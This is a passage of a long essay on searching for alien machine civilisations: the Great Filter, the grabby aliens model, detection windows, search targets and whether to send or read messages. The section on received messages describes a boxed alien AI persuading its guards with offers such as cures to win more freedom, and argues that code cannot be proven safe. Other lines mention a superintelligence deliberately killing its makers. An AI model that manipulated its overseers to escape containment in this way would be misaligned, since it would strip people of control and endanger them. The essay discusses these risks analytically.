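so a lifetime of 100 to 200 years means one or two communicating civilisations in the Galaxy at a time. It would be no surprise that we have not heard them.

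Silence gives this theory little support, because we would also expect silence if life is rare. If the biological terms multiply to one in a million instead of one in ten, $N$ is about $10^{-7} \times L$. Even if each civilisation lasted a million years, the Galaxy would then usually have none.

Garrett's optimistic values also mean that the filter would have to stop nearly every civilisation to leave the Galaxy with no survivors. They imply one new civilisation every hundred years, or 50 million over the past 5 billion years. If one in a million had escaped, there would have been 50 survivors, and any of them could have spread.

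The standard objection is that an AI able to destroy its makers would still exist afterwards, as an artificial successor free to mine asteroids and send out probes. Garrett accepts that postbiological civilisations would be especially well suited to space travel and could spread throughout the Galaxy. He takes the absence of civilisations spanning many stars as further support for a filter. But if AI usually killed its makers and survived them, we should expect more machine civilisations.

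Defenders of the filter could reply that makers and machines would be destroyed together. Garrett's conclusion mentions disasters that end biological and postbiological civilisation alike, and the nuclear war he describes could happen while AI still depended on human factories and power stations. This reply works for early disasters, but not for a superintelligence that kills its makers on purpose, since it would have a reason to wait until it could survive without them.

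A related reply is that the machine kills its makers but then cannot sustain itself. Releasing a virus may be much easier than running mines, power stations and chip factories without people. A machine that acted too early, or misjudged its own abilities, might outlive its makers by only a few years. This could happen on some planets, but it is hard to believe it happened on nearly all of 50 million.

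Finally, the machines might survive but not want to expand, though this would have to be true of nearly all of them. This reply also changes the theory, because machine successors would be old, quiet and common instead of rare. Garrett's filter would then explain why biological civilisations are hard to hear, since their radio signals would still stop after a century or two.

### The grabby aliens model

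The update above assumed that we would almost certainly notice loud successors. In *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare*, Hanson, Martin and colleagues (2021) describe a universe in which we might not notice them. They call a civilisation "grabby" if it expands in all directions at a steady speed, visibly changes the space it controls, and stops only when it meets another grabby civilisation. No independent civilisation like ours can arise inside the space it controls.

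The model has three parameters:

- **The power $n$.** The chance that a grabby civilisation has arisen in a given region by time $t$ grows as $(t/k)^n$, if no other has taken the region first. Hanson and colleagues base $n$ on the number of hard steps in evolution. They use 6 as a middle value and treat 3 to 12 as plausible.
- **The timescale $k$.** This sets how early such civilisations appear. They estimate it by assuming that our own date is typical of the dates at which grabby civilisations begin.
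- **The expansion speed $s$.** They estimate this from the fact that we see no such civilisations.

The grabby civilisations model is meant to explain why humans appeared so early. The universe is only 13.8 billion years old, and some small stars will shine for trillions of years. If life must pass six hard, unlikely steps to produce a civilisation, a planet that has twice as long is 64 times as likely to produce one, so most civilisations should arise far in the future, around long-lived stars. Grabby civilisations, which expand and prevent others from arising in the space they take, would set a deadline. Any civilisation that had not appeared before they filled the available space would never appear.

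We could see a fast-moving civilisation only shortly before it arrived. Suppose one begins at a distance of $d$ light-years and expands at a fraction $s$ of the speed of light. Its light reaches us after $d$ years and its frontier after $d/s$ years, so our warning time is

$$d\left(\frac{1}{s} - 1\right)$$

At any moment, its light fills a sphere, and the civilisation itself fills a smaller sphere inside it. The share of the larger sphere that it has not yet reached is $1 - s^3$. Only there could anyone like us be watching. If we ignore the expansion of the universe, the numbers are:

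| Expansion speed | Places that can see it but that it has not reached | Warning if it begins a billion light-years away |
|---|---|---|
| 10% of light speed | 99.9% | 9 billion years |
| 50% of light speed | 87.5% | 1 billion years |
| 90% of light speed | 27% | 110 million years |
| 99% of light speed | 3% | 10 million years |

The galaxies that Huang and colleagues studied are typically about 280 million light-years away. A civilisation that began in one of them and expanded at 90 per cent of light speed would be visible for only about 30 million years before it reached us. If it had begun much earlier, it would already have reached us, and we would not exist to observe it.

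Hanson and colleagues think grabby civilisations could already control 40 to 50 per cent of the universe without our seeing any. They estimate that we or our descendants might meet a grabby civilisation in 200 million to 2 billion years.

Silence is weaker evidence against loud successors if they expand quickly. In the model, once expansion is faster than about three-quarters of light speed, observers like us are more likely to see nothing than to see a grabby civilisation. Suppose loud, quiet and rare successors start out equally likely, and the chance of silence given loud successors is 70 per cent rather than 1 per cent. After we account for the silence, the probability is 27 per cent for loud successors, 35 per cent for quiet ones and 37 per cent for rare ones.

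The correction applies only to machines that travel at a large fraction of light speed. Most of the probes discussed in the previous section would be far slower. If slow successors had filled many other galaxies and used much of the starlight there, we would have had plenty of time to see them, so the infrared searches are still strong evidence that this hasn't happened.

Even machine successors that expand quickly would have to be rare in any one galaxy. In the model, each grabby civilisation eventually controls between 100,000 and 30 million galaxies. If such civilisations arose often in every galaxy, one would almost certainly have taken over the Milky Way before humans evolved. This counts against frequent loud successors only if we can treat our own existence as evidence, as Baak and Snoek do and Carter did not.

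Hanson and colleagues used the empty sky to estimate expansion speed, so it does not count as a successful prediction of their model. The argument that humans are early also assumes that intelligent life required very unlikely evolutionary steps, which Mills and colleagues doubt, and that long-lived small stars have habitable planets. But the effect of expansion speed on what we can see follows from geometry, so it holds even if the rest of the model is wrong.

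The model also suggests that quiet successors are rare in our Galaxy unless quiet civilisations vastly outnumber grabby ones. If grabby civilisations develop from quiet ones, $n$ is 6 and expansion is near the speed of light, we should expect another quiet civilisation to have ever existed in our Galaxy only if there are more than 10,000 quiet civilisations for every grabby one. To expect one to be active now, the ratio must exceed 10 million if each lasts a million years. Machines that lasted for billions of years would bring that ratio down towards 10,000.

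The required ratio grows in proportion to the number of quiet civilisations. For a thousand long-lived quiet civilisations to have arisen in the Galaxy, fewer than about one in 10 million could have turned grabby. If the model is roughly right, quiet successors are less likely than the first table suggests, unless something prevents almost all successors from expanding.

### Telling rare from quiet

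An artefact in the Solar System would be the clearest evidence for quiet successors. *Opportunities for Technosignature Science in the Planetary Science and Astrobiology Decadal Survey* (2022) suggests using radar and telescopes to search places where a probe could stay for a long time, including the Lagrange points, where the gravity of two bodies helps hold a small object in place.

A thorough search that found nothing would also be informative. Suppose there is an 80 per cent chance that quiet successors, if common, would have left a detectable probe here. Failing to find one would reduce the probability of "common and quiet" from 48 per cent to about 16, and raise that of "rare" to about 84. That is a much bigger change than silence has produced so far, but it depends on successors sending probes to most stars, since machines that stayed at home would leave nothing here to find.

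If astronomers found that life had started separately on several nearby planets, the rarity of life could no longer explain why machine successors were rare. How often life starts is the most uncertain term in the Drake equation. The discovery would make quiet successors more likely, but it wouldn't show that they exist, because intelligence or technology might still be rare.

We would learn more from detecting a young civilisation like ours. If such civilisations last about a thousand years and have appeared at a steady rate for 5 billion years, finding one alive now would suggest that about 5 million had already come and gone in the same region. We would then know that civilisations were common, so the lack of visible machines would mean either that civilisations hardly ever left successors or that their successors were quiet. Garrett's filter implies the first if it destroys the machines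 too.

Hanson and colleagues assume that grabby civilisations change their surroundings in obvious ways. If that is wrong, astronomers might find faint circular borders in the sky where the appearance of galaxies changes slightly. Such borders would reveal expanding machines that we had mistaken for empty space. But a successor that stayed at home, used little power and sent no signals would be almost impossible to detect.

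## How the search for extraterrestrial intelligence would change

SETI began with radio because astronomers in 1960 had radio telescopes and assumed that other species would have them too. If most old minds are machines, astronomers have less reason to favour Earth-like planets or to expect a signal meant for us. They also cannot assume that a civilisation stays visible for as long as it lasts.

### Dick's advice to SETI

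Machines that tolerate vacuum, cold and radiation do not need a planet, so Dick thinks a search for them need not be limited to Sun-like stars or even to planets. Such machines might use radio among themselves, but he doubts they would send signals to beings as undeveloped as we are, and if they didn't, we would have to overhear their signals to each other.

Overhearing a signal meant for someone else is hard because an efficient sender aims its beam. A laser beam one arcsecond wide covers about one part in 700 billion of the sky, and a planetary radar beam two arcminutes wide covers about one part in 50 million. Anyone who is not the target will almost never be inside such a beam. Even a beam that crossed the Earth might go unnoticed. Minsky pointed out in 1971 that astronomers could not tell an efficiently coded signal from random noise, because good coding removes the repetitions that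 would distinguish it.

Dick infers from his Intelligence Principle that machines would rather receive signals than send them, since receiving adds to their knowledge. He therefore wants SETI researchers to think harder about composing messages for artificial readers. The inference is weak, because a mind that wants to learn about strangers can also send them questions, which takes little effort. Dick also suggests, based on the same principle, that machines might study young species from close by, as anthropologists study people. That possibility is as good a reason to search the Solar System as to send messages.

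Dick notes that if civilisations have a long average lifetime $L$, there are more of them for SETI to find, but their minds may differ from ours so much that no conversation is possible. If $L$ is small, we might understand them, but there would be hardly any.

SETI still searches for deliberate signals. Universe Today's *Game Theory Helps SETI Search for Alien Civilizations* describes the SETI Institute's largest campaign so far with the Allen Telescope Array, which watches the point in the sky directly opposite the Sun. An observer in that direction would see the Earth cross the Sun's face, which is how our own astronomers find many planets. Both sides could choose that moment and direction without agreeing on them beforehand. Game theorists call such an obvious meeting place a Schelling point. The method also shortens the list of targets, because the Earth can ever be seen crossing the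 Sun from only about one star in 215.

This reasoning depends on geometry, so it works as well for machines as for animals. Wright has applied the same idea to the choice of frequency across the whole electromagnetic spectrum, not just radio. He builds a list of frequencies from Planck units, which come from constants that any physicist would know, though he concedes that the list is arguably still too human. Both methods work only if the machines want to be found.

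### Garrett's detection window

The Drake equation counts a civilisation for as long as it stays detectable. Garrett argues that machine civilisations might stay detectable to us for only a few decades, however long they last. He gives each civilisation a technological level $K$ that grows exponentially from a starting level $K_0$ at a rate $\alpha$:

$$K(t) = K_0 e^{\alpha t}$$

Our instruments can detect technology only between a lower level $K_{\min}$, below which it is too feeble, and an upper level $K_{\max}$, above which it works in ways we do not know how to look for. The civilisation reaches any level $K$ at time $\frac{1}{\alpha}\ln(K/K_0)$. If we subtract the time at which it enters our range from the time at which it leaves, $K_0$ cancels and the detection window is

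$$\tau_d = \frac{1}{\alpha}\ln\left(\frac{K_{\max}}{K_{\min}}\right)$$

Garrett assumes that a technology improves about a millionfold between becoming visible and becoming obsolete. That takes about twenty doublings, so this period lasts roughly twenty times the doubling time. The last column below uses his optimistic estimate that a detectable civilisation appears in the Galaxy every hundred years.

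| Technology doubles every | $\alpha$ per year | Detection window | Visible in the Galaxy at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 years | 0.007 | 2,000 years | 20 |
| 25 years | 0.03 | 500 years | 5 |
| 5 years | 0.14 | 100 years | 1 |
| 1 year | 0.7 | 20 years | 0.2 |

The assumed range makes little difference. If technology improved by a factor of $10^{15}$ before it disappeared from view, it would go through fifty doublings, and each window would be only two and a half times as long. The growth rate matters much more, and Garrett expects AI to raise it.

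He points to the Earth as an example. Within fifty years, the sources of our radio emissions changed from a few powerful broadcasting antennas to billions of weak mobile devices that spread their signals over many frequencies. If other civilisations did the same, the Galaxy could hold many old ones whose radio phase ended long ago.

The assumption of constant growth cannot hold for long, and Garrett accepts that physical limits, moratoria or disasters could interrupt growth. If growth stops while we can still detect a civilisation's technology, the detection window lasts as long as that technology remains in use.

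A few stalled civilisations would change the result greatly. Suppose 99 civilisations in 100 pass through the window in 20 years, and the hundredth stalls inside it for a million years. The average window is then about 10,000 years, and the expected number visible rises from 0.2 to about 100, nearly all of them stalled. Garrett notes a milder form of this effect, saying that searches will tend to find civilisations that grow slowly.

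The upper limit $K_{\max}$ is harder to defend. A stronger transmitter is easier to detect, so a technology becomes undetectable only if something fainter or stranger replaces it. That may well happen to radio leakage, but a civilisation cannot avoid producing waste heat, and the more energy it uses, the more heat it gives off and the easier it is to see. Garrett also accepts that AI could build better beacons, that old beacons might run for millennia after their makers had moved on, and that structures for collecting starlight could last for millions of years.

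His formula therefore describes how long one kind of technology stays visible. It gives a good reason not to rely on radio alone, but it does not explain why searches for waste heat have found none. Garrett reaches much the same practical conclusion and wants SETI to favour large, lasting signs that do not depend on a particular technology.

Better telescopes also help more than the formula suggests. Making a telescope a hundred times more sensitive would reduce $K_{\min}$ by a factor of a hundred, which would lengthen the window by only 33 years with a five-year doubling time. But the telescope could also detect the same transmitter ten times farther away, so it could search a thousand times the volume of space. According to Universe Today's *The Square Kilometre Array Will Revolutionize the Hunt for Alien Life*, one hour with that telescope, now under construction, could reveal the equivalent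 of our mobile phone network on a planet four light-years away.

### Cold places and energetic ones

If machines need not live near habitable planets, astronomers have to decide where else to point their telescopes. Ćirković and Bradbury, in *Galactic Gradients, Postbiological Evolution and the Apparent Failure of SETI*, recommend the outer edge of the Galaxy because it is cold. By Landauer's limit, a colder computer can erase more bits with the same energy. Starlight warms any solid object between the stars, and there is less of it farther out. Beyond most of the stars, the Galaxy shines almost like a single lamp. An object at distance $R$ from the centre then settles at a temperature $T$ for which

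$$T^4 \propto \frac{1}{R^2}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \text{bits per joule} \propto \frac{1}{T} \propto \sqrt{R}$$

Supernovae and gamma-ray bursts are also much less dangerous in the outskirts. The gas there contains fewer heavy elements, which makes it harder for planets to form, but Ćirković and Bradbury count this as an advantage. Stars make heavy elements by burning hydrogen wastefully, so gas with few of them holds more unspent fuel. They expect advanced civilisations to move outwards slowly, as compact stores of information, to places that SETI has mostly ignored.

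The argument's weakness is that the gain in efficiency is so small. According to Ćirković and Bradbury's own radiation figures, starlight and the afterglow of the Big Bang together would keep a large black object in our part of the Galaxy at about 3.5 K, while the afterglow alone would keep it at 2.7 K. A machine that travelled from here to the darkest place in the universe would therefore become less than 30 per cent more efficient.

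A machine would get most of the cooling by leaving its own star. A third of a light-year from the Sun, it would already be close to 3.5 K. Going far beyond the galaxy's edge would also take it away from its fuel. If it moved from 65,000 to 130,000 light-years from the galactic centre, its bits per joule would rise by at most 41 per cent, while the stars and gas in the disc would be about 800 times sparser. Ćirković and Bradbury accept that the supply of matter limits how far out such machines could go. They also call their assumption that all advanced civilisations seek efficient computation the most controversial one they make.

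The opposite strategy is to look where energy is plentiful. Matter falling onto a black hole can release about fourteen times as much energy as the same mass of hydrogen releases by fusion. A machine beside a black hole would therefore get more computing out of each kilogram than one fusing hydrogen in deep space at 3.5 K, provided it could shed its heat at less than fourteen times that temperature, or about 50 K. If it used as much power as the Sun gives out, it would need a radiating shell about 60 times the size of the Earth's orbit, which is still smaller than some designs in the literature on advanced civilisations. A mind that wanted to think fast might choose a black hole over a small store of fuel in the cold, which might suit a more patient one.

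The fast thinker would be much easier for astronomers to detect, though we do not know which kind is more common. Wright mentions two places where other researchers have suggested looking. White dwarfs may be good targets because a species near one must have outlived its original planet, and X-ray binaries, in which a neutron star or black hole pulls gas from a companion, could power very bright beacons. Astronomers already observe both kinds of object for other reasons, so checking them would take little extra work.

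### Artefacts near the Sun

Gale and colleagues expect intelligent machines to prefer dry, cold, electrically quiet places, and suggest that a visitor might have parked a beacon at an Earth–Moon or Earth–Sun Lagrange point. Freitas and Francisco Valdes photographed the Earth–Moon points in 1980 and found no such object.

Ćirković and Bradbury favour cold places, so they look to the Kuiper belt of icy bodies beyond Neptune and to the comets farther out. Objects there are very hard to see because sunlight has to travel out to them and back. An object twice as far away looks sixteen times fainter, and a probe at forty times the Earth's distance from the Sun would look about 2.5 million times fainter than the same probe at the Earth's distance.

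In an essay for The Debrief, the Harvard astrophysicist Avi Loeb argues that machines able to leave their home system could be anywhere, so it makes sense to look first near the Sun, where the light is best. His Galileo Project has one observatory at Harvard and was building others in Pennsylvania and Nevada to search for technological objects within the Earth's orbit.

The Moon is easier to search, since spacecraft have photographed it in detail. In one project that Wright describes, researchers used a neural network to search lunar images without specifying what an artefact looks like. It picked out the Apollo 15 landing site, which shows that the method can find machinery on a natural surface, at least when the machinery is a few metres across and fairly new.

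### Messages by quantum entanglement

Gale and colleagues propose that machine civilisations communicate by quantum entanglement, in a way we could not detect, and that this may explain why we have found no signals. Entanglement links two particles so that measurements on them agree more closely than any ordinary shared history could explain. In the simplest case, measuring each particle gives 0 or 1 at random, and the two results always match.

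Entangled particles cannot carry a message by themselves, because neither side can choose the result of a measurement. Suppose one machine keeps the first particle of each pair and another machine, a light-year away, keeps the second. Whatever the first machine does to its particles, the second gets 0 half the time and 1 half the time, so it cannot tell from its own results whether anyone has measured the other particles. The machines can discover that their results agree only by comparing them, which requires an ordinary signal. This limit follows from the standard rules of quantum mechanics, so better engineering would not remove it.

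Entanglement can still help two parties share a secret key, or let a sender transmit the exact state of a particle. But the sender must also transmit two ordinary bits for each particle, and somebody must first have delivered the entangled particles. An experiment that Gale and colleagues cite linked two of the Canary Islands, 144 kilometres apart, by sending one photon of each entangled pair through the open air. A civilisation that communicated this way would have to send something across space, usually light. We might miss its beams because they were narrow, but they would be no harder to detect than any other laser beam.

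### Looking for anything unusual

If we cannot guess what alien machines would do, we could use software to look for anomalies. Such a search usually trains a program on a large body of data until it can predict what ordinary objects look like, then scores each object by how far it differs from the prediction. Wright lists several such projects. Researchers have scored how unusual millions of light curves from the Kepler space telescope look, where each curve records a star's brightness over time. The VASCO project compares old photographic plates with modern surveys to find points of light that have appeared or vanished.

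Radio astronomers are doing the same with signals. Universe Today's *AI Could Make Alien Contact More Likely for SETI's 'Project Hail Mary'* describes a system Breakthrough Listen built with the chip company NVIDIA. The system searches live telescope data for fast radio bursts more than 600 times as fast as the earlier software, with nearly ten times fewer false alarms. The project's leader, Andrew Siemion, says it could also discover kinds of signal nobody has thought of.

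Garrett would extend such searches beyond light and radio. Gravitational waves pass through dust and stars almost untouched, and their measured strength falls in proportion to distance, whereas the intensity of light falls with the square of distance. But a civilisation would need immense energy to make them, and they would carry little information. He thinks a beam of neutrinos might be more practical, because it could also pass through nearly everything, would take less energy and would carry more data.

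Most anomalies will be natural. If software flags the oddest 1 in 100,000 of a billion objects, astronomers have 10,000 objects to explain. Even if one of them is artificial, each flagged object has only a 1 in 10,000 chance of being it. Boyajian's star, which volunteers noticed in data from the Kepler telescope, is a typical case. It dimmed irregularly by up to about a fifth, and some astronomers wondered whether giant artificial structures were blocking its light. Later measurements showed that it dimmed more in blue light than in red, which fine dust would cause but a solid object would not.

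A search for anything unusual also makes the existence of alien machines hard to disprove. If the search finds nothing, a believer can say that the machines are too subtle for the software to detect. If it finds something, there is no prediction to compare it with. *Power Density as a Universal Biosignature* (2026) describes a related problem with natural models, which in a sense never fail because astronomers can always add details until they fit. Explanations involving aliens are even more flexible, because an unknown mind might do almost anything.

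The remedy is to decide in advance what would count as a detection. Researchers can plant artificial anomalies in real data and measure how many their software finds. Suppose it finds 80 per cent of the brightness dips of a certain shape planted among 10 million stars, and no real ones. Astronomers can then say with 95 per cent confidence that fewer than about four stars in 10 million show such dips, though they still cannot rule out aliens in general.

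### Telling artificial systems from natural ones

An anomaly is more interesting if it has features we would expect of an artificial system. Vidal (2013), in *The Beginning and the End*, proposes criteria from thermodynamics and from the general theory of living systems, in which living systems take in matter and energy, regulate themselves and expel waste. He also combines the Kardashev scale with the cosmologist John Barrow's scale, which ranks civilisations by the smallest objects they can manipulate. A civilisation high on both scales would use enormous amounts of energy in a very dense machine.

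Some pairs of stars look a little like this. In an accreting binary, a white dwarf, neutron star or black hole draws gas from a companion and releases a great deal of energy. Vidal suggests that some of these dense objects might be civilisations, which he calls starivores, feeding on their companions. *Power Density as a Universal Biosignature* develops the idea under the name "stellivore", and treats only the dense object as possibly alive and the companion as its food.

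Power density is the energy that flows through each kilogram of a system every second. The Sun's is about 0.0002 watts per kilogram, a resting person's is a little over 1, and that of a neutron star accreting as fast as its own radiation allows is about 6. By this measure, the neutron star is more like a living thing than the Sun is. *Power Density as a Universal Biosignature* acknowledges that a candle's power density is about 100, but argues that a candle lacks the other features of living systems.

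The reply is fair, but it means that only those other features can distinguish artificial binaries from natural ones. Gravity and gas physics already explain why matter falls onto a dense star and why some of it blows off again. They would not explain a system that behaved as if it were regulating itself, for example by keeping its output steady through changes in its companion that ought to disturb it. An astronomer who predicted this behaviour, then found it in some binaries but not in similar ones, would have evidence for Vidal's idea. A high power density alone is very weak evidence, since we would expect it whether or not the binaries are artificial.

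The astrobiologist Julia DeMarines is looking for a general test of whether a mind made something. According to Universe Today's *Are We Missing the Universe's "Noosignatures"?*, she would use the assembly index, the smallest number of joining steps needed to build an object from basic parts. We can build the string "abababab" in three steps by making "ab", doubling it and doubling it again, while a string of eight different letters takes seven. She suggests that chance alone could not have made an object whose index is above some threshold.

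Living things also have high indices, and some natural processes organise matter by themselves, so the test needs care. It would be most useful for a suspected artefact that someone could examine closely, because nobody can count the joining steps in an object seen only as a point of light.

Vidal calls a speculation scientific if we have strong reasons to think that future observations will support or refute it, and philosophical if it only extends what we know to answer a deep question. Giordano Bruno's belief in planets around other stars was philosophical in the sixteenth century and became scientific once telescopes could test it. Vidal's own idea of starivores is still mostly philosophical by this standard.

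Portal Vigília's *Avi Loeb propõe trocar SETI por SETAI* (2026) reports that in September Loeb called for a new field, the search for extraterrestrial artificial intelligence, or SETAI. Like Shostak, he thinks a species might stay biological for only a short time after inventing radio. He adds that its machines might have no curiosity about us and no wish for company, and that they might use quantum effects, gravitational waves, or even dark matter or dark energy.

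Dick made the central point in 2003, so the main additions are the name and the urgency that recent progress in AI gives it. The list of exotic technologies adds little because, according to Portal Vigília, there is no evidence that some of them are possible. A field of research needs observations that could count for or against its ideas, and Loeb's search for objects near the Sun meets that standard better than the idea of machines that think with dark energy.

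### Whether to send messages

In 1974 Drake used the Arecibo telescope to send 1,679 bits towards a star cluster some 21,000 light-years away. The number is the product of the primes 23 and 73, so a receiver could arrange the bits into a picture in only two ways. The message angered quite a few people because nobody had given permission to send it, according to Central Florida Public Media's *What comes next?* (2026).

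Schneider opposes sending messages. She argues that if the most likely listeners are superintelligences, we have little idea what they value, and we do not yet know how to control even the ones we might build ourselves. If they are not conscious, they may not recognise that anything matters to us. Michael Michaud, a former US diplomat who worked on the first protocols for a confirmed detection, also urges caution, arguing that we cannot know how extraterrestrials would react.

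Bill Diamond, who heads the SETI Institute, thinks such fears are misguided. He says any civilisation able to hear us must have survived dangers such as climate change, and so has probably become benevolent. His argument resembles Newman and Sagan's claim that only restrained civilisations last, and it is even less convincing for machines. A machine might have survived because it defeated its makers, or because its makers were careful, even if the machine itself was not. Jacob Haqq-Misra's view, featured in the Planetary Society's *Space Policy Edition* (2023), is that nobody can know in advance whether contact would be good or bad.

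A better reply to Schneider is that staying silent would not hide us. Oxygen in our air has been a sign of life for hundreds of millions of years, and our radio signals have been leaking into space for about a century. But the radio signals are faint and have reached only about the nearest 10,000 stars. The Square Kilometre Array could detect our phone network from four light-years away. A listener in Drake's cluster would need an instrument about 28 million times as sensitive.

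Machines that could cross interstellar space to harm us could probably build such an instrument. A deliberate message therefore adds danger mainly from minds that could hurt us but otherwise could not, or would not bother to, notice us. There may be few such minds, though a strong signal could still attract attention that faint leakage would not.

The case for waiting holds even if the danger is small. A reply from Drake's cluster would take at least 42,000 years to arrive, so people would lose almost nothing by putting off such a conversation for a century, and by then they might know far more about superintelligence. Waiting would also give them time to consider who has the right to speak for everyone on Earth, a question the philosopher Chelsea Haramia raises in Central Florida Public Media.

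### Whether a received message could be made safe

Even a civilisation that only listens might face a risk. Michael Hippke and John Learned argued in 2018 that nobody could be certain of making a complex message from space harmless. People could study a short text or a picture on paper, but a long message might need a computer to unpack it. It might also contain a program, perhaps an AI that offered to answer questions.

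Hippke and Learned considered running such a program on an isolated computer on the Moon, with bombs ready to destroy it. The weak point would be the people guarding it. The program would be useless unless it could talk to them, but then it could offer them things they badly wanted, such as a cure for a disease, in exchange for a little more freedom. A superintelligence would have many chances to find an offer they would accept.

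Nor could anyone rely on inspecting the code before running it. Suppose a checker could correctly determine, for every program, whether it would ever do harm. Someone could write a program that ran the checker on itself and then did the opposite of the result, so no such checker can exist. People might still be able to prove that some programs are safe and refuse to run the rest, but they probably couldn't prove it for a program as complicated as a mind.

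An ordinary computer virus is less of a worry, because a sender a thousand light-years away could not know the flaws in our machines. Its program could do little until somebody chose to run it. But a radio message reaches half the Earth at once, so every government and many private groups with a large dish could record the same program, and it could do harm if even one of them ran it carelessly.

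Such a message could also be an easy way for machines to spread. It travels at the speed of light and needs no factory at the other end, because the receivers supply the computer. Messages that persuaded their receivers to send them on would become the most common, even if few senders had intended it. Still, Hippke and Learned thought the danger very small and the possible benefits very large, and they recommended reading a message if one arrived. That is reasonable for anything simple enough to study on paper. If the message is a program, people could keep the recording unopened for as long as they liked instead of running or destroying it.

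### Alien AI as an existential risk

The economist Wim Naudé argued in *Extraterrestrial Artificial Intelligence: The Final Existential Risk?* (2023) that people have neglected the possibility that alien AI could destroy humanity. Such fears are as old as SETI. In *SETI, artificial intelligence, and existential projection*, Charbonneau (2024) describes how scientists at the first US–Soviet conference on SETI, in 1971, spent an afternoon discussing whether AI would transform the world or destroy it. She suggests that the Cold War may have encouraged such thoughts.

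A common version of the argument is the "dark forest", named after a novel by Liu Cixin. On this view, nobody can be sure of a stranger's intentions, and a weak civilisation can become strong before its neighbours find out, so the safest policy is to stay hidden and destroy anyone who reveals themselves. Machines that want to survive would have reached this conclusion long ago.

An attack is not obviously the safest policy, though. It might reveal the attacker to a third party, and it might leave survivors. Machines that accepted the reasoning for attacking would also have had little reason to wait for radio signals. They could have detected oxygen in the Earth's air hundreds of millions of years ago and removed the danger before intelligent life evolved. Our existence suggests that no such machines have been near us, but this evidence is weaker than it looks, because if they had come, we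 would not be here to consider the question.

The premise that they would want something from us is no stronger. Instrumental convergence gives machines a reason to gather matter and energy, but they could get both from the Galaxy's hundreds of billions of other stars, nearly all of them without inhabitants who might resist. A machine that used up every star it reached would eventually come here whether or not we had sent a message.

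If hostile machines were certain to arrive at some random moment in the next billion years, the chance that they would arrive in the next century would be one in 10 million. The risk is more urgent only if something we do brings them here. If a signal we sent attracted machines 100 light-years away, and they set out at once at a tenth of the speed of light, they would arrive about 1,100 years after we sent it. A program hidden in a message could do damage much sooner, because the message might already be on its way.
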